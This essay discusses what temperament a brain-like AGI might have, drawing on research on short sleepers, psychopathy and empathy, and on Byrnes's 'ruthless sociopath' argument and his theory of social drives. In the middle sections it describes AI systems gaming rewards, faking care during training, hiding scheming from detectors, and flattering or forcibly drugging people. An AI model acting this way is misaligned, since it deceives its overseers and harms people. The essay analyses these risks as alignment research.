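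The nearest human cases are people with familial natural short sleep, an inherited trait that lets them feel well rested after only four to six hours of sleep a night. According to *Total Wake*, researchers found a variant of the gene DEC2 in two members of one family, who slept for 6.25 hours on average. They found a variant of another gene, ADRB1, in a second family, whose affected members slept for four to six hours. Mice with the same ADRB1 variant slept about 55 minutes less than other mice.

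*Circadian Regulation in Diurnal Mammals* reports that people who naturally need little sleep have less daytime sleepiness, greater resilience to stress and fewer symptoms of depression than relatives without the trait. Ying-Hui Fu, who led the genetic research, describes them in UCSF's *After 10 Year Search Scientists Find Second Short Sleep Gene* (2019) as more optimistic, more energetic and better at multitasking. Knowable Magazine's *Genetics of people who need little sleep* also lists ambition and a high pain threshold. In a story carried by the Genetic Literacy Project, a researcher named Jones said that many of them ran marathons and that it was "torture for them to do nothing".

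If these descriptions are right, natural short sleepers differ from other people in more than the hours they are awake. The DEC2 variant increases the production of orexin, a brain chemical that promotes wakefulness, so *The new science of sleep* describes its carriers as having an amplified drive to stay awake. The same change might also make them restless and ambitious, though nobody has shown this. An AGI that never slept because it had no need to might lack that extra drive, and short sleepers would then be a poor guide to its temperament. These accounts also cover short sleepers' energy and mood but not their kindness or honesty, which would matter more in an AGI.

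The genetic evidence has become weaker too. *The impact of Mendelian sleep and circadian genetic variants* (Weedon, Jones and colleagues, 2022) looked for the same variants in UK Biobank, a large health study whose participants had not been chosen for unusual sleep. The 69 carriers of the ADRB1 variant reported averaging 7.1 hours a night, compared with 7.2 for non-carriers, and none reported four hours or less. Ten carriers of the DEC2 variant averaged 7.3 hours. Researchers noticed the original families because they slept so little, and other genes or habits may have contributed to their short sleep. Selection could also partly explain the cheerful temperament, if energetic short sleepers are more likely than miserable ones to volunteer for research.

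Even the most extreme of these people fall far short of a machine that never rests. Someone who sleeps four hours a night instead of eight has 25% more waking time. An AGI that never slept would have 50% more than the eight-hour sleeper, even if it thought no faster, and could work at full concentration throughout.

### Whether more intelligence would change motives

Byrnes does not know whether the greater intelligence of an AGI with ten times the neurons of a human brain would systematically change what it wanted. He sees no obvious connection between intelligence and good character in people. The mathematician Emmy Noether was brilliant and, as far as he can tell, a good person. William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later campaigned for eugenics, was also very clever, but Byrnes has a very low opinion of him. Even if psychologists found a reliable relationship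 in humans, Byrnes would hesitate to extend it far beyond the human range.

*Is There a "Gifted Personality"?*, which compares members of the high-IQ society Mensa with the general population, describes openness and neuroticism as the only two of the "big five" personality traits with consistent links to giftedness. It cites meta-analyses in which intelligence has a correlation of 0.25 to 0.33 with openness to new ideas and experiences, and of −0.10 to −0.15 with neuroticism, the tendency to worry and feel distressed. That leaves out agreeableness, the trait that covers compassion and cooperation.

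Individual studies sometimes find a link between intelligence and agreeableness. Colom and Shih Ma (2024), in *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology*, gave nine ability tests and a personality questionnaire to 299 university students in Spain, 83% of them women. General ability and agreeableness had a correlation of −0.24, so the cleverer students tended to be slightly less agreeable, but this accounts for only about 6% of the variation in agreeableness. If both traits follow a bell curve, 31% of students two standard deviations above average in ability would still be more agreeable than the average student. The result also comes from a single group of young university students, so it may not apply to other people.

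Extending such a trend to an AGI would multiply its uncertainty. With 299 students, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between ability and agreeableness runs from about −0.34 to −0.13. For someone two standard deviations above average in ability, the predicted agreeableness is between 0.3 and 0.7 standard deviations below average. For a mind 20 standard deviations above average, it would be between 2.6 and 6.9 below, assuming the trend stays linear, which nobody has the data to check. IQ scores are based on people's rank in a population, and the cleverest of eight billion people would be only about 6.3 standard deviations above average, so it is unclear what a score 20 standard deviations above average would mean.

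People differ in intelligence because of their genes, health and schooling, among other things, and any of these might also affect their personalities. Adding simulated neurons would involve none of these causes, so a correlation between intelligence and personality in students cannot show how adding neurons would affect a mind's motives, even if the resulting mind were only slightly more intelligent than the students.

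Byrnes's theory suggests that intelligence could change motives without changing the innate drives. A better learner would form different concepts and notice different opportunities, so the same drives could produce different desires. A compassionate person who learns how much pain fish can feel may start to care about fish, while a swindler who learns more about people becomes better at cheating them. If learning more has such opposite effects, the correlation between intelligence and kindness could be close to zero even though intelligence mattered a great deal in each case. The effect of ten times as many neurons might then depend mostly on which drives the designers gave the AGI.

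## A mind with no empathy circuitry

A brain-like AGI with curiosity and a reward for doing its job, but no innate drive that makes other people's feelings matter to it, could still learn a great deal about those feelings. Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is knowing what another person feels, from affective empathy, which is being moved by it. A nurse uses cognitive empathy to notice that a silent patient is frightened, and feels affective empathy if the patient's fear also causes a pang and a wish to help. Brain-imaging studies link the two to separate but interacting networks, according to *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions*.

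An AGI without empathy circuitry would probably be good at cognitive empathy. Beren Millidge points out in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that anything that learns to predict its surroundings has a strong reason to model what people think and feel, because this helps to predict what they will do. Byrnes agrees, but the two disagree about affective empathy. Millidge expects it to appear by itself in a brain-like learner, while Byrnes expects it to be absent unless somebody works out how to add it.

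### The "ruthless sociopath" argument

Byrnes makes his case in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. He uses "ruthless sociopath" to mean an agent that is indifferent to others' welfare, and to norms and virtues, except where these affect its own goals. It would lie, cheat and steal whenever that served its goals, and would not care whether its programmers lived or died. Someone who is kind to friends and cruel to enemies does not meet this definition. The agent need not be malicious or infallible.

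The argument has six steps:

1. An AI that can run innovative companies for years, or invent new sciences, is not choosing its actions at random. Something must explain how it finds the very few actions that work.
2. Only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI imitates skilled humans, or it wants certain things to happen and searches for actions that will bring them about. Byrnes calls the search "consequentialism".
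3. Imitation cannot take an AI far beyond what humans already know, so an AI that goes far beyond it must search.
4. This kind of search looks for whatever scores highest, by any means available.
5. Nothing in the search itself makes other people's welfare count.
6. The AI will therefore be callously indifferent by default, unless someone adds a drive that prevents it.

Step 3 is the most disputed. Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for thousands of years, then opening it to see whether they have built up new sciences, as humans have since 30,000 BC. He thinks they would need to choose which new ideas to keep based on results, and that learning from results would gradually override whatever decency they had absorbed from human writing. One reader replied that people invent things, so an AI that imitated people well enough would invent things too. The case for worrying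 about a brain-like AGI doesn't depend on who is right, because its designers would build it around reward and search from the start.

There is good evidence for step 4. Byrnes cites a case from a collection DeepMind published in 2020, in which researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The program learned to flip the red block upside down instead. Byrnes argues that a more capable system would treat gentler-sounding objectives in the same way. Such a system would take "it's good if the human is happy" as an instruction to maximise the probability that the human is happy, which forcible drugging might achieve, and "it's bad to lie" as "it's bad to get caught lying".

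To illustrate step 5, suppose an AGI is choosing between a plan that harms nobody and earns 100 points of reward, and a plan that ruins a thousand families and earns 101. If the reward function does not mention families, the AGI picks the harmful plan for one extra point. If the AGI loses w points for each ruined family, the harmful plan is worth 101 − 1,000w, so even very little concern for others (any w above 0.001) would change the choice. The difficulty is making the penalty track actual ruin, since an AGI that loses points only when it learns of a ruined family could avoid the penalty by not finding out.

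### Objections to the argument

Humans are the obvious counterexample, since they search for ways to get what they want, and have built a civilisation by doing so, yet most of them are not ruthless sociopaths. Byrnes replies that evolution put social instincts into the human reward function, so humans show that a powerful searcher can care about others, but not that it will do so without something like those instincts. He adds that some human sociopaths are intelligent and competent, which suggests that a mind can learn well without caring about others. He thinks there is probably a way to build a non-ruthless AGI, but that nobody has found it.

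Another reader doubted that an AI would need special machinery to care about others. The reader argued that our ancestors needed allies, and people who exploited their friends tended to lose them, so evolution favoured people who really cared. If other capable AIs judged an AI's behaviour throughout training, the same pressure might lead it to care too. Byrnes answers that evolution selected among reward functions, whereas AI developers normally write one and keep it fixed while the system learns. During that training, an AI that only pretends to care can copy any behaviour that earns a caring AI its reward.

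The same reasoning implies that evolution should have given people a ruthless desire for grandchildren instead of love and curiosity. Byrnes replies that evolution had no way to wire such an abstract goal into a brain, and that humans are not good enough at long-term planning to have pursued it well. The reply is plausible, but it would support his argument less if developers began to choose reward functions by automated trial and error, as evolution did.

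The same reader argued that pretending is hard work. Someone who faked affection for a partner while secretly exploiting them would have to keep two stories straight, and would probably slip. Byrnes thinks keeping two stories straight is easy, since people can discuss a television plot and then the actors and the script. In his view, lying exhausts most people because they care about the person they are lying to, and an AGI without empathy would not find it exhausting for this reason.

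Overseers could also look inside an AI, which nobody can do with a dishonest human. Byrnes accepts that this could be an important caveat. But if the overseers found the AI scheming, he says, retraining it from scratch in the same way would produce another schemer, and training it until the detector no longer flagged it could teach it to hide its thoughts. He seems too dismissive here, because even if a reliable detector couldn't fix a scheming AGI, people could use it to avoid releasing one.

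A more technical objection is that a planner has no direct access to the world, so its search maximises its own learned estimate of the value of imagined outcomes. That estimate could assign high value to concepts such as loyalty or promise-keeping, and the search would then favour loyal plans. The reader who raised this objection acknowledged that a long enough search may find plans that the estimate scores as loyal but are not.

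Others expected the market to solve the problem, since customers would refuse to buy AIs that behaved badly and developers would have years to learn from their mistakes. This would help with misbehaviour that customers notice, but would do little about an AGI that had learned not to get caught.

The objections leave step 5 mostly intact, provided that learning does not supply some concern for others by itself. Millidge thinks that it does.

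### The case for empathy by default

Millidge starts from nearly the same picture of the brain as Byrnes. In both, part of the brain learns to predict how rewarding a situation would be, and Millidge calls this part a reward model. No animal can experience every possible situation, so the reward model has to estimate the reward of unfamiliar situations from how closely they resemble familiar ones.

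A person's brain uses many of the same neurons to represent burning their own hand and watching someone else burn theirs, because both events involve heat, skin and pain. If the reward model treats similar patterns similarly, it will rate the other person's burn as bad too, even though the reward function is entirely selfish. To prevent this, the brain would have to store every concept twice, once for itself and once for others, which would take up to twice the space and twice the experience to learn.

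A toy model shows how this could happen. Let the predicted reward be

a × (someone is in pain) + b × (I am the one in pain)

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. Suppose that the learner has so far met only its own pain, which brings a reward of −10. Any a and b that add up to −10 fit this experience. A simple learning rule that starts both at zero and adjusts them equally will settle on −5 for each. The first time the learner sees somebody else in pain, it predicts a reward of −5, and so finds the sight unpleasant.

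If Millidge is right, empathy should come in degrees and be stronger towards those who seem more like oneself. People do empathise more with members of their own group, and less with species more distantly related to us. Every animal with this kind of brain should also have some empathy. Rats become more sensitive to pain when they see another rat receive shocks, and will forgo food if the lever that delivers it also shocks another rat. Elephants and dolphins nurse injured companions that are not their relatives.

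Millidge thinks people can learn to suppress their default empathy, so human cruelty doesn't necessarily contradict the theory. In one brain-recording study, Israeli and Palestinian adolescents' brains responded at first to the pain of both groups. A moment later, they inhibited the response to the other side's pain and increased the response to their own side's.

Whether an AGI empathised with humans would depend on how similar its representations of humans and of itself were. It would probably learn from human writing and work on human projects, which should make them more similar. But it would run in a data centre, have no body and be able to copy itself. Millidge suggests testing for empathy during training by showing the system people in various situations and measuring its predicted reward, and perhaps editing its internal representations to extend its empathy to humans.

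### Tofu and feta

Byrnes accepts that this kind of spillover happens, but thinks further learning soon removes it. In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), he compares tofu with feta. They look alike and you can pick up either with a fork, so a child who loves tofu might like feta at first sight, but only until the first bite. Adults have separate opinions about the two foods, although they represent both with many of the same neurons.

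Eating tofu and watching a friend called Ahmed eat it are also similar, but only the first fills your stomach. Byrnes argues that a brain that can tell tofu from feta can certainly tell itself from Ahmed, and will learn to find eating tofu rewarding and watching Ahmed eat it neutral. A baby who enjoys hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else hugged, but the expected pleasure does not follow, so the reward model stops predicting it.

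The toy model behaves as Byrnes predicts. When the learner sees someone else in pain, it expects −5 and gets 0. If each sighting removes a tenth of the error, the prediction shrinks to −5 × 0.9²⁰, or about −0.6, after 20 sightings. The learner's own pain still brings −10, so b grows to make up the difference. With enough experience of both, a ends at 0 and b at −10, and the empathy is gone. Millidge's point about storage also loses its force, because the learner needed only one extra number to record whose pain it was, not a second copy of the concept of pain.

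Yet adults wince when they see someone punched in the stomach, decades after they should have learned that it doesn't hurt them. Byrnes's explanation is that a needless flinch does little harm. If a movement in the corner of your eye has a 2% chance of preceding a blow, tensing your stomach is worthwhile even though you will do it 50 times for each blow that lands. Learning should therefore correct needless flinches only slowly. Byrnes expects it to correct choices about what to do much better, because they matter more and the brain devotes far more neurons to them (he guesses 10,000 times as many). So the wince is poor evidence that people would give something up to spare a stranger pain. The hungry rats are better evidence for Millidge, since they did give something up, though they might equally have an innate drive that evolved for this purpose.

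Spillover might not help others even if it lasted. One reader pointed out that if I see you enjoying chocolate, the spillover may make me think that chocolate is good for me, and we then compete for the last piece.

### Default empathy as raw material

Adults do care about each other, so something must stop ordinary learning from erasing the spillover. When Byrnes raised this problem with Millidge in 2023, Millidge agreed that people often lose empathy through repeated exposure, and described the default signal as a "low level substrate" for other mechanisms to work on. For example, a brain region could detect whether the person who set off the signal was a friend or an enemy, and issue a real reward or punishment accordingly. This would produce shared happiness when the person was a friend, and could produce schadenfreude when the person was an enemy.

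Byrnes's own theory is close to this. He thinks "I am happy" and "Ahmed is happy" will always overlap, because both thoughts use the concept of happiness, and that evolution probably built on this overlap. The brain may be able to detect when a thought simulates somebody else's feelings, and then withhold the correction that would normally follow or do something more elaborate. One response he proposes is Sympathy Reward, which makes a friend's happiness rewarding.

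On this middle view, a brain-like learner produces the raw material for empathy on its own but needs a further mechanism to keep it and direct it. Neither Byrnes nor Millidge can yet specify that mechanism in humans. A reader suggested that a suitable childhood might be enough, because a small child does better when its parents are well and happy, and so could learn to value the happiness of others as a habit. Byrnes doubts that such a habit would last, since he was forbidden to drive throughout his childhood but started driving without a second thought once he was old enough.

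The middle view seems the most likely of the three, because it explains both how people learn to tell tofu from feta and why they stay attached to one another. On this view, an AGI with no empathy circuitry might show some concern for people early in training, when its developers were watching most closely, and lose it as it gained experience.

Researchers could test this part of the dispute by training small reward-learning agents in a shared world, rewarding each one only for its own condition, and measuring whether its predicted reward still responds to the others' injuries after long training. If the response persisted, Byrnes would have to explain why, but if it faded, Millidge's theory would need the extra mechanism from the start.

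### Psychopathy as the nearest human case

Psychopathy is the human condition closest to an absence of affective empathy. Clinicians usually assess it with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), on which a trained interviewer gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of 20 items, such as superficial charm, callousness and poor control of behaviour. The usual threshold for psychopathy is 30 points out of 40. Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, combined 16 samples with 11,497 adults and estimated that 4.5% were psychopathic by various definitions, but only 1.2% by the PCL-R.

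People high in psychopathy have less empathy than others, but the gap is much smaller than the popular image suggests. *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (Campos, Pasion and colleagues, 2022) pooled 477 records covering 142,692 people. Groups high in psychopathy scored 0.40 standard deviations lower than others on affective empathy and 0.22 lower on cognitive empathy. If the scores follow a bell curve, about a third of ordinary people have less affective empathy than the average member of a high-psychopathy group. The gap is modest partly because people can get a high PCL-R score largely through impulsive and criminal behaviour. Callous traits alone correlated more strongly with affective empathy, at −0.34 to −0.46.

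Whether cognitive empathy is also impaired depends on how psychologists measure it. In *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits*, people with more psychopathic traits rated themselves as worse at understanding others (a correlation of −0.55 after adjusting for age and gender), but on a test of how well they understood others' emotions, the correlation was only −0.04. Affective empathy on the same test still fell as psychopathic traits rose (−0.35). *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy* likewise found no relationship between prisoners' PCL-R scores and their ability to judge emotions from photographs of eyes. People can therefore read feelings well while being less moved by them, as both Byrnes and Millidge would expect.

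Harma Meffert and colleagues tested whether psychopathic people are unable to share feelings or just don't do so spontaneously. They scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people while they watched films of two hands touching in loving, rejecting, painful or neutral ways. The participants then watched the films again after being told to empathise with the people in them. Finally, a researcher touched the participants' own hands in similar ways, to locate the brain regions that respond when they were touched themselves.

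During the first viewing, these regions were less active in the offenders than in the other group. With the instruction to empathise, the difference nearly disappeared. The University of Groningen's *People with psychopathy can empathize with others* (2013) describes this as a capacity for empathy that is less automatic than in other people, and suggests that therapists might teach patients to use it deliberately.

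Shane and Groat (2018), in *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, questioned this interpretation because the offenders might have been thinking harder about the other person's pain without feeling anything. Shane and Groat asked 67 people on probation or parole, 15 of them with PCL-R scores of 30 or more, to look at unpleasant pictures and either react naturally or try to strengthen or weaken their emotional response. The high scorers reacted less than the others when simply watching. When they tried to feel more, activity rose in brain regions involved in emotion, and their ratings of their feelings broadly matched the scans.

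*An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* (Decety, Chen and colleagues, 2013) reports a less hopeful result from 121 male prisoners, 37 of whom scored 30 or more. The prisoners saw photographs of hands and feet in painful situations, such as a finger caught in a door, and imagined this happening either to themselves or to someone else. When high scorers imagined their own pain, the anterior insula, a region involved in the unpleasantness of pain, responded at least as strongly as it did in low scorers. When they imagined another person's pain, it responded more weakly than in low scorers, while the ventral striatum, which is involved in anticipating reward, was more active. Decety and colleagues therefore raise the possibility that some high scorers enjoyed imagining another person in pain.

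Different instructions may explain part of the conflict. Meffert and colleagues asked people to share a feeling, whereas Decety and colleagues asked them to imagine an event, which they could do without trying to feel anything. All three experiments measured brain activity or reported emotion, not whether participants later treated others better. Still, they suggest that many psychopathic people have working circuitry for affective empathy but seldom use it. An AGI built without that circuitry would not have this unused capacity. If its designers told it to empathise, it might describe a person's pain more accurately but be no more inclined to prevent it. There may be no human who completely lacks affective empathy.

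Millidge gives another reason not to treat psychopathy as a loss of empathy alone. Psychopathic people often take reckless risks, feel little emotion of any kind and learn poorly from punishment, and many have an underactive amygdala. Millidge infers that their reward models are faulty in general, and that their lack of empathy is one symptom. If so, psychopathy does not show what would happen to an otherwise healthy learner without social drives.

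Even a callous person with a high PCL-R score has several things that an AGI without empathy circuitry might lack:

- some affective empathy, which an instruction may strengthen
- an ordinary aversion to their own pain, which gives punishment something to work on
- a body that needs food and sleep, and that the police can lock up
- other social motives, such as a wish for admiration, which make them depend on other people to some extent.

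The AGI might in turn have things that the psychopathic person lacks:

- patience, since nothing about missing empathy requires poor self-control
- a normal ability to learn from punishment, including learning which kinds of misconduct people detect
- no pleasure in cruelty, because a mind to which suffering means nothing has no reason to seek it out.

Impulsivity matters most for predicting behaviour. According to Shane and Groat, the average imprisoned psychopath has convictions for five serious crimes by the age of 40. Researchers know so much about psychopaths because they are caught repeatedly. An AGI that was equally callous but could wait years for a good opportunity might have a clean record until then, so these offenders' criminal histories would be a poor guide to how early its developers would notice a problem.

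Psychopathic people also live among people who mostly do care about others. By the PCL-R estimate, about one adult in 80 is psychopathic, and the rest can warn each other, refuse to cooperate with them and staff the courts. If a company ran a million copies of one AGI, every copy would lack the same motives, including any assigned to watch the others.

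## Some social instincts without the others

The designers of a brain-like AGI could give it compassion but not spite, or a wish to be liked but not compassion. They could also make one social instinct stronger than it is in any person. How easily they could do this depends on how brains produce these motives. Byrnes suspects that compassion, spite and the wish to be liked all come from one small mechanism in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he calls the "compassion / spite circuit".

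### How the circuit would work

Suppose you hear that your friend Ahmed has lost his job. The news feels bad, although the Steering Subsystem has no concept of a job, so some signal that it can use must have reached it. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes that this happens roughly as follows:

1. Innate detectors in the brainstem respond to faces, voices, touch and the way people walk. They switch on a signal that means "thinking of a person". A learned predictor can switch on the same signal, so it also works when Ahmed is only in your thoughts.
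2. For a fraction of a second, this signal turns your attention away from the state of your own body.
3. The part of your cortex that represents feelings then settles on whatever fits your other thoughts. Those are about Ahmed, so it represents how Ahmed seems to feel.
4. A Thought Assessor that learned to recognise displeasure from your own experience responds to this representation. Since the "thinking of a person" signal is on, the Steering Subsystem treats the displeasure as Ahmed's.
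5. A friend-or-enemy setting determines whether you get reward or punishment. If Ahmed is a friend, his displeasure brings punishment. If he is an enemy, it brings reward.
6. Your arousal, meaning the jolt of alertness you feel at the thought of Ahmed, determines how large the reward or punishment is.

Byrnes calls a brief, involuntary reading of another person's feelings a "transient empathetic simulation" (*Intro to brain-like-AGI safety 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*). He distinguishes it from ordinary empathy, which is slower, often deliberate, and makes your own feelings match the other person's. Transient simulations can serve cruel motives as well as kind ones. Envy, for example, could be a punishment that occurs when you are unhappy and notice that someone else is happy.

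The Thought Assessor learns only while your attention is on your own body, so it never gets the correction that would train it not to respond to Ahmed's displeasure.

As a rough formula, the reward is

f × a × p

where p is how good or bad the other person seems to feel, f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and a is arousal. If a neighbour is upset (p = −2, f = 1, a = 1), you get −2. If your boss is equally upset and matters more to you (a = 3), you get −6. If the upset person is an enemy (f = −1, a = 1), you get +2. Byrnes gives no numbers, and he thinks that very high arousal can be unpleasant by itself, so the true relationship would be more complicated.

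Other circuits would control the friend-or-enemy setting, and Byrnes does not specify most of them. One circuit might move the setting towards "friend" for people who are present when good things happen, such as someone who feeds you when you are hungry.

### Four rewards

The circuit has no separate part that detects whether Ahmed is thinking about you. Byrnes argues that it doesn't need one, because its strongest triggers are eye contact, a face turning towards you and someone saying "hey", and the other person is nearly always thinking about you at those moments. If Ahmed looks pleased just then, he is probably pleased with you, so you learn to want his good opinion as well as his happiness.

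In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes sorts the circuit's output into four kinds of reward:

| | The other person is not thinking about you | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to think well of you |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight with them |

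The two rows would be easier to separate than the two columns. Byrnes suspects that different groups of cells handle friends and enemies, but that the same cells produce both Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. Which reward becomes stronger would depend on when the circuit fires. Someone who reacts strongly to eye contact but barely reacts to a voice across the room would get most of their social reward while other people were thinking about them. They would grow up caring more about admiration than about others' welfare. Byrnes suggests that the reverse happens in many autistic people, who may notice everyone nearby but find eye contact so intense that they avoid it.

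A designer could use the same principle. An AGI that only watched videos of people might develop Sympathy Reward but not Approval Reward, since the people in a video never react to the viewer. To develop Approval Reward, it would have to talk to people who could judge it.

### What would confirm the theory

Nobody has found this circuit. Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the learned predictors, but he calls his specific examples of social instincts "much more new and speculative, and are oversimplified at best".

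Neuroscientists could look for the "thinking of a person" signal by finding the brainstem's face detector, tracing which groups of cells it connects to and studying each group in turn. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain would help, and Byrnes thinks one could be ready within years. He expects the friend-or-enemy setting to consist of two groups of neurons that inhibit each other, like those for hunger and fullness. If experimenters could switch an animal's setting from friend to enemy, the theory implies that the animal would stop working to relieve a companion's distress and start working to prolong it.

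Existing animal experiments support only the friendly half. Byrnes cites studies in which rats chose the maze arm that helped another rat, and freed trapped rats they felt friendly towards, but a simpler drive could explain both results, such as one that makes the sound of a contented squeak rewarding. Rats attack rivals, but in fixed ways that may be reflexes, and Byrnes found no evidence either way on whether they look for new ways to hurt a rat they hate. Researchers could test this by teaching rats to press a lever, then checking whether they learn to use it against a rival when they gain nothing else by it.

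The theory also predicts that people who are hard to arouse, such as thrill-seekers, care more about status relative to compassion than others do. Psychologists could test this with questionnaires. Byrnes hasn't checked it and doesn't consider it a strong prediction, because many other things affect both traits.

### Sympathy without approval

An AGI with Sympathy Reward but no Approval Reward would want people to feel good, whether or not they agreed to what it did to them. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes predicts that it would maximize pleasure as ruthlessly as an AGI with no social drives would pursue its own goals, which he calls "bliss-maxxing". It might strap everyone to tables with heroin drips in their arms, or kill everyone and fill the universe with "hedonium", hypothetical matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. Because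 the reward depends on how people feel, their wish to go on living ordinary lives would count only if frustrating it made them unhappy, and the heroin would prevent that.

Sympathy pushes people weakly in the same direction. Byrnes thinks it gives them some motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, or to rescue someone from a struggle they find meaningful. He thinks it also contributed to the use of lobotomies.

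Sympathy can also make people less helpful. The punishment comes from noticing that someone is suffering, so people can avoid it by looking away, no longer seeing the sufferer as a person, deciding that the sufferer is unimportant or an enemy, or persuading themselves that the sufferer is fine. An AGI that controlled its own cameras could look away more thoroughly than any person. Sympathy is also easy to exploit, because anyone who could act miserable would have some control over the AGI.

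If Byrnes's account of autism is right, the nearest human cases are autistic people with ordinary compassion and comparatively little wish to be admired. The fact that they don't drug their neighbours is only slightly reassuring, because they generally have some Approval Reward and many other motives, and none of them has had the power to drug a whole population.

### Approval without sympathy

An AGI with Approval Reward alone would want people to think well of it. Byrnes expects that it would flatter them if it cared most about their immediate reactions. If it cared about their eventual opinion, he expects that it would brainwash them, and then perhaps alter their brains so they could admire it more than anyone can now admire anything.

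Honesty would be hard to teach through approval alone. Suppose the AGI seeks the approval of a supervisor called Hugh. Hugh likes many of its answers, some honest and some not. These answers have only his approval in common, so the AGI learns to want his approval. It also learns to seem honest more easily than to be honest, because Hugh reacts immediately to the impression it makes.

Approval Reward has a better side in people, who can get a little of it just by imagining how they would look to somebody they admire. Byrnes thinks pride grows out of this habit. Some people try to behave in ways that Jesus, or even a favourite cartoon character, would approve of. Nobody can brainwash a cartoon character, so this kind of pride gives people no reason to manipulate anyone. Byrnes wavered on whether such pride would last in an AGI powerful enough never to fear getting caught, and concluded that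 it could, but only in certain kinds of design.

Vain people who care little about others are common, though few of them lack sympathy altogether. One reader told Byrnes that she had almost no concern for other people's feelings but was extremely sensitive to their opinion of her. Byrnes thought it more likely that she had the concern but did not notice it, since she also found it hard to recognise her own emotions. Other people lack both concern for others and the wish to be liked, as some psychopaths appear to. Byrnes thinks this is because low arousal weakens everything the circuit produces. If so, psychopathy would be a poor model for an AGI with just one of the four rewards.

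### Both together

Most people have both motives and do not drug their unhappy friends. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward is usually the stronger motive when the two conflict, because people take pride in respecting others' wishes and would be ashamed to be seen overriding them. But Approval Reward can restrain people only from what their peers dislike. Many colleagues approved of the doctors who performed lobotomies, and António Egas Moniz won a Nobel Prize in 1949 for introducing the operation.

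Nobody knows how strong each drive would have to be in an AGI. Byrnes argues that a suitable balance exists, though he accepts that his argument isn't airtight. An overwhelmingly strong Sympathy Reward would make the AGI force pleasure on everyone, and a vanishingly weak one would have no effect. At some strength in between, it should do something useful without overriding the AGI's other motives.

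A simple calculation shows how it could fail. Let w be the strength of Sympathy Reward, and suppose the AGI faces two decisions:

- It can quietly help a stranger. This is worth 5 points of sympathy and costs 1 point of effort, and nobody will ever know. The AGI helps if 5w is more than 1, so w must be above 0.2.
- It can drug someone by force. This is worth 100 points of sympathy and costs 50 points of disapproval. The AGI does it if 100w is more than 50, so w must be below 0.5 to prevent it.

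Any setting between 0.2 and 0.5 gives the desired behaviour in both cases. If the AGI then invents a drug that is ten times as pleasant, forced drugging is worth 1,000w, so w must be below 0.05 to prevent it. An AGI with such a low setting would no longer help the stranger, so no setting works unless disapproval increases along with the temptation. A balance that developers had tested thoroughly could therefore stop working as soon as the AGI had better technology.

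Byrnes also considers a slower failure, in which an AGI that wanted to respect social norms and make everyone feel blissful might gradually change the norms until people accepted the drugs. He used to suspect that this problem was insoluble in principle. He now thinks that an AGI that took pride in its effect on the world could notice what it was doing and object, but he still thinks the plan could fail this way in practice.

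Byrnes's preferred design adds a strong dislike of confusion. A man who loves the taste of wine tends to admire wine experts, and so becomes proud of his own expertise. In the same way, an AGI that loved understanding things might admire people who explain them truthfully, and take pride in doing the same. Byrnes traces his own scrupulous honesty to this process. He would like to build a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI" that works out how to protect the world from dangerous AI and tells people what it has found. He expects the plan to fail, but thinks the alternatives are worse. This AGI's temperament would be closer to a real person's than most of the others discussed here.

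### Drives stronger than in any human

Designers could also raise compassion above the human range, as Byrnes points out in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*. A drive is strong only relative to other drives, because multiplying every reward by ten would not change which plan scored highest.

Leaving out some human drives can take an AGI outside the human range even if none of the others is made stronger. Suppose, for illustration, that Sympathy Reward supplies 10% of everything a person finds rewarding. If designers copy it at the same strength but leave out hunger, pain and other drives that together supply 80%, it supplies 10 of the remaining 20 points. That is half of the AGI's reward, five times the human share.

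Very strong sympathy might not produce more help. The worse it feels to see someone suffer, the more an observer gains by looking away. Byrnes compares this to how people treat litter in a park. They may pick up a single piece but will go somewhere else if rubbish covers the ground. An AGI with extreme compassion might force pleasure on people or avoid finding out how they were.

### Removing spite

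The simplest edit Byrnes considers is fixing the friend-or-enemy setting permanently at "friend". The f in the formula would then always be positive, so Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward would never occur.

Byrnes argues that such an AGI could still resist a bully, because sympathy for the victims would give it a reason to act and it could work out how through ordinary planning. This seems right, although the AGI would also feel sympathy for the bully. It would probably choose the mildest method that worked, and it might be lenient with a bully who was good at faking distress.

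Losing anger could have less obvious drawbacks. A reader asked Byrnes why people punish those who break harmless rules, such as unwritten rules about clothes. He suggested that people first get angry with anyone who makes their own lives worse. Everyone then learns what anger signifies, and people begin to show it to advertise which norms they support. If so, an AGI that could never see anybody as an enemy might follow norms without learning to enforce them.

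A more basic difficulty, which Byrnes raises in the 2026 *Notes*, is that leaving out a major emotion might damage the circuit itself. The Thought Assessors learn to recognise a feeling in others from the AGI's own experience of it, so if the AGI had never felt spite, they would have nothing to learn from. The AGI could still know that a person was feeling spiteful, as someone born blind can know that a tomato is red, but this knowledge might never reach the circuits that issue reward.

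It is unclear how much harm this would do. As Byrnes describes it, Sympathy Reward only needs to detect pleasure and displeasure, and a spite-free AGI would have both. But people tend to assume that others feel as they themselves would in the same situation. An AGI that was always sorry to see anyone lose might assume that a gloating rival was sorry too, at least until it learned otherwise.

Byrnes mentions two ways round the problem. Designers could include spite at a very low level, or perhaps only during training. On his theory, desires fade once they stop predicting reward, so any spiteful desires should disappear after the designers switch the drive off.

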